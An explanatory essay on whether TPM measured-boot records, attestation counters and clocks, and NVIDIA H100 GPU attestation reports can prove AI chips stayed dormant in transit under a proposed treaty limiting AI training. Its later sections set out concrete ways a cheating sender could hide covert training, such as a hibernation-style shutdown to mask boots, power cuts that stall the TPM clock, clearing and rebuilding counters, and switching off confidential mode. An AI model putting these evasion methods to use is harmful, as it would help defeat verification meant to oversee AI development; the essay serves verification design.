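# Signed boot records and remote attestation logs as proof of AI chip dormancy

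## What would a proof of dormancy have to show, and what tools are on offer?

Suppose a pallet of four servers leaves a data center, each server holding eight AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. Ten days later it arrives at a facility where inspectors monitor every chip. The sender says nobody switched the chips on along the way, and the inspectors want evidence. The machines' own records might provide it. Modern servers and accelerators log parts of their start-up, and they can send a distant party a signed report on their identity and current state, a technique called remote attestation.

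A proof of dormancy must show that a chip neither booted nor ran a workload between dispatch, when the sending site gives up control of it, and receipt, when the receiving site takes control. The verifier is the party that checks the evidence. For the pallet, that might be an international inspectorate or the government of a rival state.

### Why ten days matter

Most proposals for limiting AI development by treaty rely on tracking chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of such a treaty. It would require states to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators into declared facilities. States would give fourteen days' notice before moving chips, inspectors could watch the move, and the treaty's technical body could demand chain-of-custody records.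 Owners would have to power off chips if nobody could verify what they were doing, and inspectors or some approved mechanism would continually check that the chips stayed off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar chain of custody, with a verifiable record of where each chip goes, who controls it and how its holder uses it.

The draft treaty requires approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic unit of arithmetic in AI training) and bans runs above 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s reach the lower figure in 7.3 days. If the pallet carries H100s, its thirty-two chips would get there in under four days, and in ten they could do nearly three times as much. Reaching the banned level in ten days would take roughly 1,170 chips, or about 37 such pallets, working as a single cluster the whole time. But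 the same draft gives states 120 days to bring their scattered clusters together, so the treaty itself would lead to shipments of that size. A cheat would still need a building on the route with enough power and cooling, and time to set the servers up and pack them away again.

Unproven dormancy also complicates the accounting of chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach in which a data center registers what its chips did and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Ten days in transit amount to 7,680 chip-hours for this pallet, and a verifier has to count them as available unless there is evidence that the chips were dormant.

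Other ways of monitoring chips work poorly in transit. One promising method infers a chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers at known places. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that this method gives little visibility during shipping and warehousing, before anyone has deployed the chips. A chip that is switched off cannot respond. Records inside the hardware are attractive because they travel with it, but any verification that relies on features built into the chip has severe security problems, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

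### No power, no boot, no workload

The strongest claim a sender could make is that no power reached the chips, which would establish dormancy because a chip without current computes nothing. But this is stricter than an agreement needs, and harmless events would make it false. For example, if a warehouse technician plugs in a server to see whether it still works, parts of the circuit board draw current even if no accelerator starts. The claim is also hard to support with a chip's own records, since a circuit that receives current but runs no code may be unable to record it.

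A claim of no boot means that no chip began its start-up sequence, the series of programs that turns a powered circuit into a usable computer, though current may have reached the board. A claim of no workload is weaker still, because the chips may have started, perhaps for a self-test, as long as nobody gave them a computing job such as a training run.

The treaty is mainly concerned with workloads, but the stricter claim that a chip has not booted is more practical to prove. A boot is a single event with a definite beginning, and it normally runs the manufacturer's code before the owner's software, so the manufacturer can build a recorder into that step. A workload is whatever the owner runs afterwards, in software that the owner controls.

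If an accelerator was off at dispatch and did not boot before receipt, it cannot have run a workload in transit, because it has to boot before it can run a job. The proof has to show that the chip was off at dispatch because a chip that stayed powered, from a generator in the truck for instance, could compute for ten days without booting again. A boot in transit shows that dormancy failed and that the sender owes an explanation, but not that anyone trained a model.

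Evidence of dormancy has to concern the right chips, and identifying chips is the part of the problem that existing tools handle best. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone. Attestation would work well against this kind of fraud because a replica has no signing key and so cannot answer a challenge, unless someone has extracted the key from the real chip.

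### Hashes, signatures and measured boot

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short number, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the file changes the number completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to construct a file whose hash matches a number chosen in advance. Anyone who holds the hash of an approved program can therefore check that a copy is identical without trusting whoever supplied it.

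A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The holder of the private key computes a number from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that number, and nobody without the private key could have produced it. In attestation, the private key sits in the hardware. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes a device with a unique built-in key pair. The vendor issues a certificate for the key pair, and the device uses it to sign claims about itself. The key that signs these claims is called the attestation key.

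Any scheme that uses signed boot records or attestation logs to prove dormancy relies on a component that nobody can check from outside. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, maintains the standard for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in a server that stores boot hashes and signs statements about them. The group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) says the standard depends on roots of trust, parts of a system that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". A certificate can give the verifier reasons for that trust, such as who made the part and how strictly an outside laboratory evaluated it, but the verifier still has to trust the part. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists a version from March 2026 as the latest.

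Measured boot combines these pieces. When a server powers on, its processor first runs a small piece of start-up code that the owner cannot easily alter. That code hashes the next program, sends the hash to the TPM, and only then lets the program run. Each program does the same for the one after it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of attestation, gives the example of code in read-only memory that measures (hashes and records) a bootloader, which in turn measures the operating system's kernel. It adds that the bootloader must have no way to alter its own measurement. Otherwise a doctored bootloader could replace its hash with a clean one.

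The TPM prevents that swap with its platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software can read a PCR but cannot set it to a value of its choosing. The only way to change a boot register while the machine is up is to extend it:

```
new value = H(old value || measurement)
```

Here H is the hash function and the two bars mean that the second number follows directly after the first. Say that a server loads firmware with hash m1, then a bootloader with hash m2, then a kernel with hash m3, and that the register starts at zero. It passes through three values:

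```
P1 = H(0  || m1)
P2 = H(P1 || m2)
P3 = H(P2 || m3)
```

The last number, P3, depends on all three measurements and their order. If the kernel had been measured before the bootloader, the second step would have produced H(P1 || m3), and the third step would have produced a different P3. Osborn and Challener (2013), in an introduction to the TPM, therefore treat a PCR value as standing for one unique sequence of extensions. They assume that a hash function never gives two inputs the same output. This is strictly false, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but it holds in practice as long as nobody can find such a pair.

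The formula also prevents anyone from withdrawing an entry. Suppose that m3 was the hash of a malicious kernel and that an intruder wants to return the register to P2, as if the kernel had never loaded. The boot registers have no undo command, so the intruder would have to extend the register again with some measurement x such that H(P3 || x) = P2. The intruder can choose any x, and the tutorial from tpm2-software, a project that publishes open-source TPM tools, demonstrates a command that extends a register with whatever hash the user supplies. But finding the right x means running the hash function backwards, which for SHA-256 would take on the order of 2^256 guesses. Arthur and Challener's *Platform Configuration Registers* also concludes from the one-way hash that measurements cannot be removed. This protection lasts only until the TPM resets, as it does when the server restarts, because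 the boot registers then return to their starting values.

A verifier cannot tell from a single number such as P3 which measurements went into it, so the machine also keeps an event log, an ordinary file outside the TPM that lists them. The owner can edit this file, but the verifier runs the listed measurements through the formula in order and compares the result with the PCR. If someone has changed, dropped or moved a line, the two numbers will not match.

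Two limits of the design matter for the pallet. A TPM records only the values that some other component feeds it, as Birkholz and colleagues note. A server's TPM also covers only that server's start-up, so other devices inside the same case may need recorders of their own. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes data-center machines with several roots of trust, one of which measures what booted on the main processor and another what booted on a plug-in network card. If someone took the accelerators out of the four servers and ran them in a different chassis, the TPMs in the original servers would hold no trace of it, and only a record on the accelerators themselves could show it.

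### One attestation exchange, from challenge to verdict

At the receiving facility, the inspectors plug in the first server and boot it. Their computer already holds the manufacturer's certificate and a list of reference values, the hashes the manufacturer publishes for approved firmware and drivers.

The inspectors' computer starts the exchange by sending the server a challenge, which contains a nonce (a newly generated random number) and a list of the PCRs to report. The server passes the request to its TPM. The TPM reads those registers, hashes their contents into one digest, places the digest and the nonce in a standard structure, and signs the structure with its attestation key. The result is an attestation report, called a quote in TPM terminology.

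The TPM standard prevents a server's owner from writing a false report and having the TPM sign it as its own. Every message the TPM generates from its internal state begins with a fixed marker. When outside software submits data for signing, the TPM checks the first few bytes, and if they match the marker, it does not issue the ticket needed to sign the data with the attestation key. A genuine signature from that key on a message with the marker therefore means that the TPM composed the message.

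The server sends back the quote, the event log and the certificate for the key. The software that carries them needs no special trust, since it cannot alter a signed report without spoiling the signature. The inspectors' computer then runs its checks:

1. The certificate leads back to the manufacturer, so that the key belongs to a genuine device.
2. The signature on the quote matches that key.
3. The nonce in the quote is the one just sent, which rules out a recording of an old report.
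4. The event log, run through the PCR formula, reproduces the signed values.
5. Each entry in the log matches a reference value.

The server passes if every check succeeds. Google runs a version of this across its data centers, including just before it schedules work on a machine, and compares the measurements with a signed policy for that machine. A machine that passes receives the credentials it needs to do useful work, and one that fails goes to automated repair.

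Google attributes most failed attestations to bugs in software rollouts, not malice, and an inspectorate should expect the same. A server that fails at the receiving dock warrants questions, but Google's experience suggests the most likely cause is a firmware version missing from the approved list. Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can wrongly condemn AI hardware worth millions. A false alarm between two governments could do more damage than that.

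### A present state and a past event

Every check in that exchange concerns the server's state when the nonce arrives. This is deliberate, because a bank or cloud customer wants to know whether a machine is safe to use in the next few minutes, and its history hardly matters for that purpose. A proof of dormancy has to cover the machine's history and show that its chips were not used for ten days.

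The nonce is of limited help here. It proves that the TPM signed the report after the verifier issued the challenge, but it does not date the report's contents. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the values in a report may have been produced long before the signing, for example at boot, and that a nonce gives no way to tell how much earlier. Dating the values would not help either, because on the receiving dock the measurements in the PCRs come from the boot that the inspectors have just performed.

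Computer-security researchers have faced the same difficulty with malware that erases itself. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020), named for "time of check, time of use", explains that attestation as usually practiced gives no information about a device's software before the current check or between two checks. Malicious code can therefore infect a device, do its work and erase itself before the next check, and the report will be clean. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) confirms that this limit applies even when the report is authentic. A covert boot could go undetected in the same way. Someone could unload the pallet on day two, train on the accelerators for five days with the manufacturer's approved firmware, switch them off and send them on. At receipt, the certificate would be genuine, the nonce would be right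 and every hash would match its reference value.

The 2020 work also proposes a remedy, RATA, which adds a small hardware component that stores the time of the last change to program memory in a place no software can write to. Every later report includes that time, so malware that deletes itself cannot hide that it changed the memory. But RATA is designed for simple embedded devices, and it detects changes to code. The five-day training run on the pallet need not change any firmware, so a recorder like this could miss it. To prove dormancy, the hardware would have to record each start, even if nothing on the chip had changed, and keep that record through a loss of power. A TPM quote already contains one such field, a count of the TPM's own resets, but the PCR values beside it start over with every boot.

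## What does a measured-boot chain reveal about earlier boots?

If someone booted one of the pallet's servers on day two and ran it until day seven, the measured-boot record that the inspectors read on day ten would not show it, because the PCRs and event log describe only the current boot. The signed report containing the PCRs also includes a clock, two counters and a flag, which do retain some history.

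### Each boot starts a new chain

Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025), which defines the TPM's commands, requires a server to send its TPM an initialization signal whenever it starts to boot, and at no other time. Software must not be able to produce this signal without also resetting the machine. After the signal, the start-up firmware sends a startup command, and if the last shutdown was an ordinary one, the TPM returns the boot PCRs to their starting values. This protects the record of the current boot, because a malicious program cannot reset these registers and keep running. However, every ordinary boot also erases the values left by the previous one.

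PCRs reset at every restart. Otherwise they would hold a different value after each boot, and a verifier would have nothing fixed to compare them with. Microsoft's *Decode Measured Boot logs to track PCR changes* says that BitLocker, Windows' built-in disk encryption, depends on particular PCR configurations, and that certain changes put a computer into recovery mode. This works only if the same software produces the same values each time. So if the covert boot on day two loaded the approved firmware and kernel, its PCRs ended at the same values that the inspectors read on day ten.

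The event log also covers only the current boot. The tutorial *What Attestation is* describes it as covering a system's changes from power-up to its current state. The blogger mjg59 (2023) explains in *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* that the machine keeps the log in RAM, which loses its contents without power. When the server was turned off on day seven, the log of the covert boot disappeared too, unless the operating system had saved a copy.

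A log that fails to match the PCRs does not indicate an earlier boot either. mjg59 found a machine where a bug caused the mismatch. The processor had measured part of the security configuration before the firmware ran, and the firmware, which writes the log, recalculated that measurement and got a different value. The mismatch showed that at least one entry for the register was wrong, but not which one. To find the wrong entry, mjg59 attached a logic analyzer to the wires that carry data to the TPM, captured the measurements during a boot and put the true value into the log, which then matched. Inspectors could do this on the receiving dock for a boot they watch, but not for any boot on day two, which would already be over.

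### Old logs are ordinary files

Some systems keep logs of past boots. Windows saves them in C:\Windows\Logs\MeasuredBoot, and Microsoft explains how to decode them into text or XML. Administrators use them to learn when a PCR changed and why a computer went into recovery mode. The files have numbered names such as 0000000005-0000000000.log, so the folder can look like a chronological record of the machine's boots.

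An inspector should not rely on a log from an earlier boot. The PCR values from that boot are gone, so running the log's entries through the PCR formula gives a number with nothing to compare it to. Someone who obtained a quote during that boot and kept it could still check the log. Without such a quote, the owner could have edited the log or made it up.

A cheater may not need to edit or delete anything. Windows adds to the folder only when Windows is running, so someone who removes the server's drives and boots the server from another disk leaves the folder unchanged.

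*Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), the Trusted Computing Group's volume on TPM architecture, suggests a partial remedy in which software stamps each event log with the TPM's boot counter. Deleting one boot's log then leaves a trace. If the saved logs carry the stamps 55, 56 and 58, boot 57 took place and its log is missing. The owner cannot edit the counter like a file because it is inside the TPM.

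### What raises the two boot counters

Besides the PCR digest and the nonce, the TPM signs its own firmware version and four clock fields, which the standard names Clock, resetCount, restartCount and Safe. The counters depend on how the TPM went down and how it came back up:

| Type of startup | Typical occasion | Boot PCRs | resetCount | restartCount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM Reset | ordinary boot, or boot after a power cut | start afresh | rises by 1 | returns to 0 |
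| TPM Restart | return from hibernation | start afresh | unchanged | rises by 1 |
| TPM Resume | waking from sleep | return to their saved values | unchanged | rises by 1 |

A Restart or a Resume is possible only if software told the TPM to save its state before the power went off. After an ordinary shutdown command, or none, the next startup is a Reset. The TPM's restartCount also rises when the processor launches a newly measured environment on a machine that is already running.

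The standard explains the purpose of resetCount with an example close to the case of the pallet. A machine attests to a trusted state, switches to an untrusted one, carries out a transaction, resets, and attests to a trusted state again. The counter lets a verifier see that the machine has reset since the first report, so the transaction may have taken place in the untrusted state. Without it, the second report would hide that possibility.

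But a Reset returns restartCount to zero, so a cheat could hide an earlier boot. Suppose a server's last quote before it leaves shows a resetCount of 57 and a restartCount of 0. The sender then shuts it down with the command that saves the TPM's state, as if for hibernation. When someone boots it on day two, the TPM goes through a Restart, which leaves resetCount at 57 and raises restartCount to 1. On day seven the cheat shuts the server down normally. The inspectors' boot on day ten is then a Reset, and the counters read 58 and 0, just as they would if the sender had shut the server down normally and nobody had booted it before the inspectors did.

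The two counters therefore do not add up to a complete count of boots. An inspector can close this gap by doing the last shutdown in person, because the next boot will then be a Reset, no matter who starts it.

The counters miss other events as well. resetCount rises only when a Reset succeeds, which requires the startup command. The TPM waits for that command, but the TPM itself doesn't stop the rest of the server from running. If someone replaced the start-up firmware with a version that never sends the command, the server could boot and compute without raising either counter. Some hardware makes that substitution difficult. With Intel's Boot Guard, as mjg59 describes, the processor checks that a trusted key signed the firmware before running it. The counters also don't change if power reaches the board without starting the TPM, or if the server stays switched on for the whole trip.

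### A clock that runs only with power

The TPM's Clock field counts milliseconds while the TPM has power and stops when the power goes off. Authorized software can move it forward, but only clearing the TPM for a new owner can move it back. A server that ran from a generator for all ten days would add about 864 million milliseconds to Clock without raising a counter. The five-day covert run would add about 432 million, even if the cheat had used the state-saving trick to hide the run from resetCount.

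The TPM's Clock value is not exact, because the standard allows some timekeeping error and lets authorized software adjust the rate. In the worst case, according to the Trusted Computing Group, the TPM could run 32.5 percent fast or slow. At the slowest rate, five days would register as about 3.4 days, which is still far more than a server would gain from a quick test in a warehouse.

A cheat could hide more running time by cutting the power. The TPM keeps the running value of Clock in ordinary memory and copies it to permanent memory only periodically, because frequent writing wears out some kinds of permanent memory. The copies may be up to 2^22 milliseconds (about 70 minutes) apart. An orderly shutdown saves the current value, but if the power fails just before a copy is due, Clock returns to the last saved value and loses up to 70 minutes.

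The standard describes how someone could exploit this to make the TPM's time effectively stand still, by repeatedly switching the machine on for less than the interval between copies and then switching it off without an orderly shutdown. Hiding five days of work this way would take more than a hundred sessions. Each boot after an abrupt power-off is a Reset, so resetCount would also rise by more than a hundred.

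The cheat might combine the two methods by sending the state-saving command early in each short session and cutting the power before the TPM next copies Clock. Clock would then advance in each session only by the time before that command, and resetCount would not rise until the final boot. Whether this works would depend on how the TPM saves its state and how often it copies Clock. Some TPMs may copy it every few seconds, which would make the method useless.

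A large rise in Clock can also have an innocent cause. The standard expects managed sites to set Clock forward after each start to make up for the time the machine was off. If the receiving site did so before anyone took a reading, ten days of dormancy and ten days of computing would look the same. Clock works as a usage meter only if the parties agree not to adjust it. A small rise is therefore better evidence than a large one, because software can set Clock forward but not back.

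The last field, Safe, is a yes-or-no flag. It changes to "no" after a disorderly shutdown, meaning that Clock may be repeating values it has already reported, and returns to "yes" the next time the TPM copies Clock to permanent memory. If the sender shut a server down properly but the first quote taken on the receiving dock has the flag at "no", the inspectors should ask why. Someone may have booted the server and cut the power, though a stray command to the TPM after the shutdown command can have the same effect. A "yes" is not evidence of dormancy, because a covert run that ends with a normal shutdown also produces it.

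### What clearing the TPM does

The command TPM2_Clear, which prepares a TPM for a new owner, wipes the history in these fields. The Trusted Computing Group specifies that it sets Clock, resetCount and restartCount to zero and Safe to "yes", and TPM code in Google's Android repository does the same. The command also blanks the owner's password and replaces the secret seed from which the TPM derives the owner's storage keys.

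After a clear, the cheat can try to restore the old values by using the blank owner password to set Clock forward to any plausible value and rebooting normally to raise resetCount. If resetCount was 57 before the clear, restoring it takes 57 reboots, or less than ten hours at ten minutes each.

The change of seed can reveal that the TPM was cleared. If the attestation key belongs to the owner's storage hierarchy, the TPM can no longer load it after the clear. A verifier that kept the public key will then find that the server cannot produce a matching signature.

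TPM2_Clear does not change the endorsement seed, however, and the same seed and template always give the same primary key. After the clear, the cheat could therefore recreate an attestation key derived from that seed and sign the rebuilt numbers with it.

Blocking TPM2_Clear helps only in part. The command needs either the lockout password, which also governs the TPM's defense against password guessing, or the platform authorization, which belongs to the server's firmware. Someone with the lockout password can disable the command but cannot enable it again. Someone with the platform authorization can disable and enable it, and the TPM resets that authorization to empty at every ordinary boot so that the first firmware to run can set it. An inspectorate could therefore use the lockout password to disable the command, but a sender who controls the firmware could enable it again.

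### Why one reading is not enough

A resetCount of 58 means only that the TPM has reset 58 times since its last clear. All of those resets could have happened before the server left, or ten of them could have happened in transit. To use the counter, a verifier needs to have kept an earlier signed value from the same TPM.

Ordinary attestation services may not keep reset counts. *What Attestation is* notes that a service can use resetCount to tell whether a machine has rebooted, but only if it stores and updates the counts, which complicates a database spread over many computers. The tutorial prefers designs in which the service stores as little as possible between messages. An inspectorate relying on a data center's existing attestation records might therefore find no past reset counts in them.

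The choice of signing key also matters. When the key is outside the endorsement and platform hierarchies, the TPM disguises the reset count, restart count and firmware version in a quote by adding a secret constant to each, but leaves Clock unchanged. Each key has its own constants, which stay the same for as long as the key exists. Without this disguise, the combination of the three values could be unusual enough to show that two signatures came from the same machine, even if the owner had used different keys to prevent that link.

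Suppose the constant added to resetCount is 1,000,000. A true count of 57 appears as 1,000,057, and a later count of 60 appears as 1,000,060. The verifier cannot tell how many times the server has booted in total, but the difference of three is correct. The comparison fails if a different key signed the second quote, because that key has a different constant. Some protocols in the tutorial use a new key for each attestation, which protects against replayed messages but prevents the verifier from comparing the disguised counts.

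A quote signed with a key from the endorsement family gives the true counts, but such a key can survive a clear. A verifier could ask each server for two quotes, one signed with an endorsement-family key to get the true counts and the other with a storage key that a clear would destroy.

### A whole server and a crate of loose boards

All these fields belong to the TPM, so they can provide evidence about a shipment only if the TPM is in it. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes the TPM as a security subsystem embedded on the motherboard. In a server with eight accelerators, the motherboard is usually separate from the boards that carry the accelerators.

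The pallet of four complete servers is the favorable case because the accelerators travel inside the servers, and each server has its own TPM. If someone boots one of the servers unmodified in transit, its TPM runs, and the counters and Clock record some of what happens, subject to the gaps above. This record covers only the server, so it misses any time the accelerators spend in another machine.

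Suppose that the sender removes the accelerator boards, packs all thirty-two accelerators into crates and keeps the servers, along with their four TPMs. If the TPM counters read 57 when the crates leave and 57 ten days later, that is evidence only about four servers with no accelerators in them. At the receiving site, technicians install the boards in other servers, whose TPM counters may read 12 or 212. Those counts are also irrelevant, because these servers had no connection to the boards until the boards arrived.

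Both sites could supply genuine quotes with valid signatures and matching event logs, but these records would not cover the ten days in between. During that time no TPM was attached to the accelerators unless a cheat had put them into a third server, and the inspectors would not know which server to check.

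## What does a data-center GPU's attestation report contain, and what does it leave out?

A crate of loose accelerator boards has no TPM in it, but the accelerators may be able to attest without one. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential-computing mode, which isolates and encrypts a user's workload. It has its own signing key and produces its own attestation report. The key stays with the chip, so inspectors could check all thirty-two accelerators on the receiving dock even if the sender had kept the servers. They would learn which chips had arrived and what firmware they were running, but almost nothing about the previous ten days.

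### How much outsiders can see

NVIDIA publishes overviews of the design, but most of the firmware is closed. The most detailed outside examination is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. The team worked on a server with eight H100s and assigned one of them to a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's owner cannot read it.

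The researchers could observe whatever passed between the GPU and its software. NVIDIA's kernel driver, which the operating system uses to control the GPU, is open source, so they added monitoring code to it and followed the launch sequence. They extracted attestation reports and certificate chains by intercepting functions in the driver and in nvTrust, NVIDIA's published attestation software. For closed-source software, they loaded modified libraries and recorded the calls that passed through.

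Gu and colleagues could not access the firmware inside the GPU, so they had to infer which part of the chip does what. Their sources disagreed about attestation, the function that matters most here. According to a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's own conference, a small on-chip processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) handles it, but according to NVIDIA's patents, another processor called SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues lean towards SEC2, and add that it makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, but closed firmware creates a further problem for an inspectorate, because nobody outside NVIDIA can establish whether the chip keeps some record of its use that it never reports.

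### From a fused key to a signed report

NVIDIA burns a different private identity key into fuses on each GPU during manufacturing. According to the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. Gu and colleagues conclude that only SEC2 can read the fused key.

When the GPU starts, its secure boot blocks any firmware that lacks a valid NVIDIA signature. A server's measured boot records what runs without blocking any of it.

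Gu and colleagues take the secure boot order from an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's developer forum. On boards with an external security chip, that chip comes first. The FSP follows, then the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, and then SEC2. If the board has the external chip, both that chip and the FSP's read-only memory check the FSP's firmware before it runs. The handover from the GSP to SEC2 takes place entirely inside the GPU, so Gu and colleagues could not confirm it by observation.

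Part of the GPU's firmware comes from the host server. The driver loads the GSP's firmware into the server's memory and asks the FSP to start it. The FSP checks the signature on a small first image, which then checks and loads the main one. Running the thirty-two loose accelerators in transit would therefore require servers to put them in.

The GPU does not sign its reports with the fused key directly. It mixes the fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive an attestation key:

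```
attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)
```

Nertney writes that the GPU generates this key deterministically at each full chip reset, so the same inputs always give the same key. If the formula above has no other inputs, a GPU derives the same key every time it boots with the same firmware. Booting different firmware would change the key, but the old key would return with the old firmware. An inspector who finds the same attestation key at dispatch and at receipt therefore learns that the chip and its firmware are the same, but not whether the chip booted in between.

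A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA. The chain starts with NVIDIA's root certificate, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the authority that provisions the chips, the individual GPU's identity key and that GPU's attestation key. The last two come from the GPU and the other three from the driver. The verifier's software replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a doctored driver could otherwise supply a false root and a false chain beneath it. The software also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

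The verifier's software then sends the GPU a nonce of at least 128 bits, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it. The body of the report consists of 64 records, each containing the measurement's type, its size, and the hash of a component. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU board.

The verifier uses those two version numbers to fetch the right reference values. NVIDIA generates and signs a file of these values for each driver build and each VBIOS build. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, the files contain SHA-384 hashes, which are in the same family as SHA-256 hashes but longer. The verifier compares each record with the values that the files allow. If any record doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can mark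 the GPU as ready and give it work.

### What the 64 records measure

NVIDIA groups the measured components into six categories:

- fixed hardware settings
- the firmware and VBIOS
- the state of the hardware as it initialized
- "runtime" states and settings during operation
- the microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed proprietary data, whose content NVIDIA does not describe

The records cover less than their names suggest. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that a GPU still passed attestation after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver. The reply explains that the records cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The driver itself runs on the host's processor, so a check of the host has to cover it. Someone could therefore run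 the accelerators in transit with an altered driver, and the GPU's report would be clean even if inspectors requested it while that driver was still running.

The word "runtime" could also mislead, because the checked records can't hold a history of what a GPU has run. They have to match reference values that NVIDIA fixed for all GPUs of the same kind when it built the driver or VBIOS. If the records included a boot counter, a healthy GPU would fail the check after its next start, and a TPM's boot PCRs start afresh each time for the same reason. Including hours of use or a list of jobs would also make healthy GPUs fail.

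In one documented case, the reports did reflect a past event. Some chips of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, develop faults in a memory channel. NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently disable the faulty channel by programming a fuse, so the owner need not return the GPU. NVIDIA warned customers that this repair changes the chip's measurements and that driver versions before 550.127.05 do not recognize the change. As a result, GPUs that were working normally failed attestation with messages about mismatched measurements.

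The repair showed up because it permanently changed something the report measures, which training a model does not do. A repair could also cause an honest shipment to raise an alarm. If the sending site had repaired two of the thirty-two accelerators and the inspectors had older reference values, those two would fail at receipt even if nothing had happened to them in transit.

### The claims list

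Users rarely read the 64 records themselves. The verifier's software turns its findings into a signed token made up of named fields, which NVIDIA calls claims. In NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the newest version of the list is 3.0. It has six claims about the attestation as a whole and 31 about each GPU. Sorted by what they describe, they look like this:

| Subject | Claims in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Identity | hardware model; a unique ID for the device; an ID for the firmware's manufacturer; the state of the report's certificate chain; IDs of the GPU's links to NVLink switches (optional) |
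| Firmware state | driver and VBIOS versions; whether the reference files are genuine and match those versions; whether the measurements match; whether secure boot is on |
| Debug state | whether the GPU's debugging facilities are on |
| Freshness | the nonce; whether the report contains the same nonce; whether the answers about revoked certificates are fresh |
| Housekeeping | version of the list; issuer and subject of the token; whether the software could read the report; overall result |

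The list has no claim for how many times the GPU has booted, how long it has been running, when it was last used or what it ran. The only calendar dates in it are certificate expiry dates. Attestation standards do define fields for boot count and uptime, so their absence reflects a choice about what to report.

Earlier versions had no such fields either. Between 2.0 and 3.0, NVIDIA replaced three yes-or-no claims about certificates with detailed ones and added four new claims, two on the versions of the reference files, one on the firmware ID in the certificate, and one holding the IDs of the switch links. These changes allow a more careful check of the GPU's present state, but the newer lists are less useful to an inspector in one respect. Version 1.0, as NVIDIA's remote service issued it, included the numbers and values of the records that failed to match. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 give only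 a success or a failure, which would make it harder to tell a repaired memory channel from something worse.

A verifier can read the signed report directly instead of relying on the claims, which is worth doing to see the individual records. But the parts of the report that outsiders have decoded contain no boot count.

### Two reports, ten days apart

Suppose the inspectors take a report from every GPU on the pallet at dispatch and another at receipt, and the sender's accomplices carry out the covert five-day training run in between. Each GPU's two reports contain the same hardware model, device ID, identity-key certificates, driver and VBIOS versions, and measurements, and the debug claim is "disabled" in both. The nonces differ because the inspectors sent different ones, and the signatures differ as a result. The pair of reports would look no different if the GPU had been switched off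 for all ten days.

Nothing in the GPU's design would have prompted it to leave a report of the five days. It signs a report only when someone requests one, and the accomplices would not have done so. According to Nertney, NVIDIA's remote attestation service keeps each nonce, with a hash of the device certificate's public key, for only 24 hours, to catch replayed reports. NVIDIA also collects the IP addresses and GPU identities of those who use its attestation services, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. Those records might show that a GPU had attested from an unexpected place during the journey, but a missing record would mean only that nobody had requested attestation.

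The GPU also works outside confidential-computing mode. Nertney calls this state "CC-Off" and describes it as standard H100 operation. The software that manages virtual machines on the host can change the mode with a command to the GPU, or someone can change it through the server's management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard. Gu and colleagues note that the setting can be stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect only at the next reset. A cheat could turn the mode off, train, turn it on again and reset the GPU, and no claim in the report covers which mode the GPU was in earlier.

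That last reset also helps the cheat by clearing the places where a finished job might have left traces. Nertney explains that, to protect the next user, the GPU locks its memory during the reset until its firmware has scrubbed it. The firmware also clears the states held in registers and on-chip memory.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) shows that a GPU can compute with confidential mode on or off. It compares the same models on one server with eight B200s, chips from the generation after the H100, changing only the mode and the type of virtual machine. On a well-configured system, running a finished model was about 1 to 3 percent slower in confidential mode, and training on all eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent slower. Asad and Grunseid also found that a test run could leave a GPU in a state where it appeared fully busy but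 delivered less work, and they recommend a reboot between runs to clear it. Jobs can therefore leave marks on a running GPU, but the marks would not survive a trip in which the cheat has to switch the servers off anyway.

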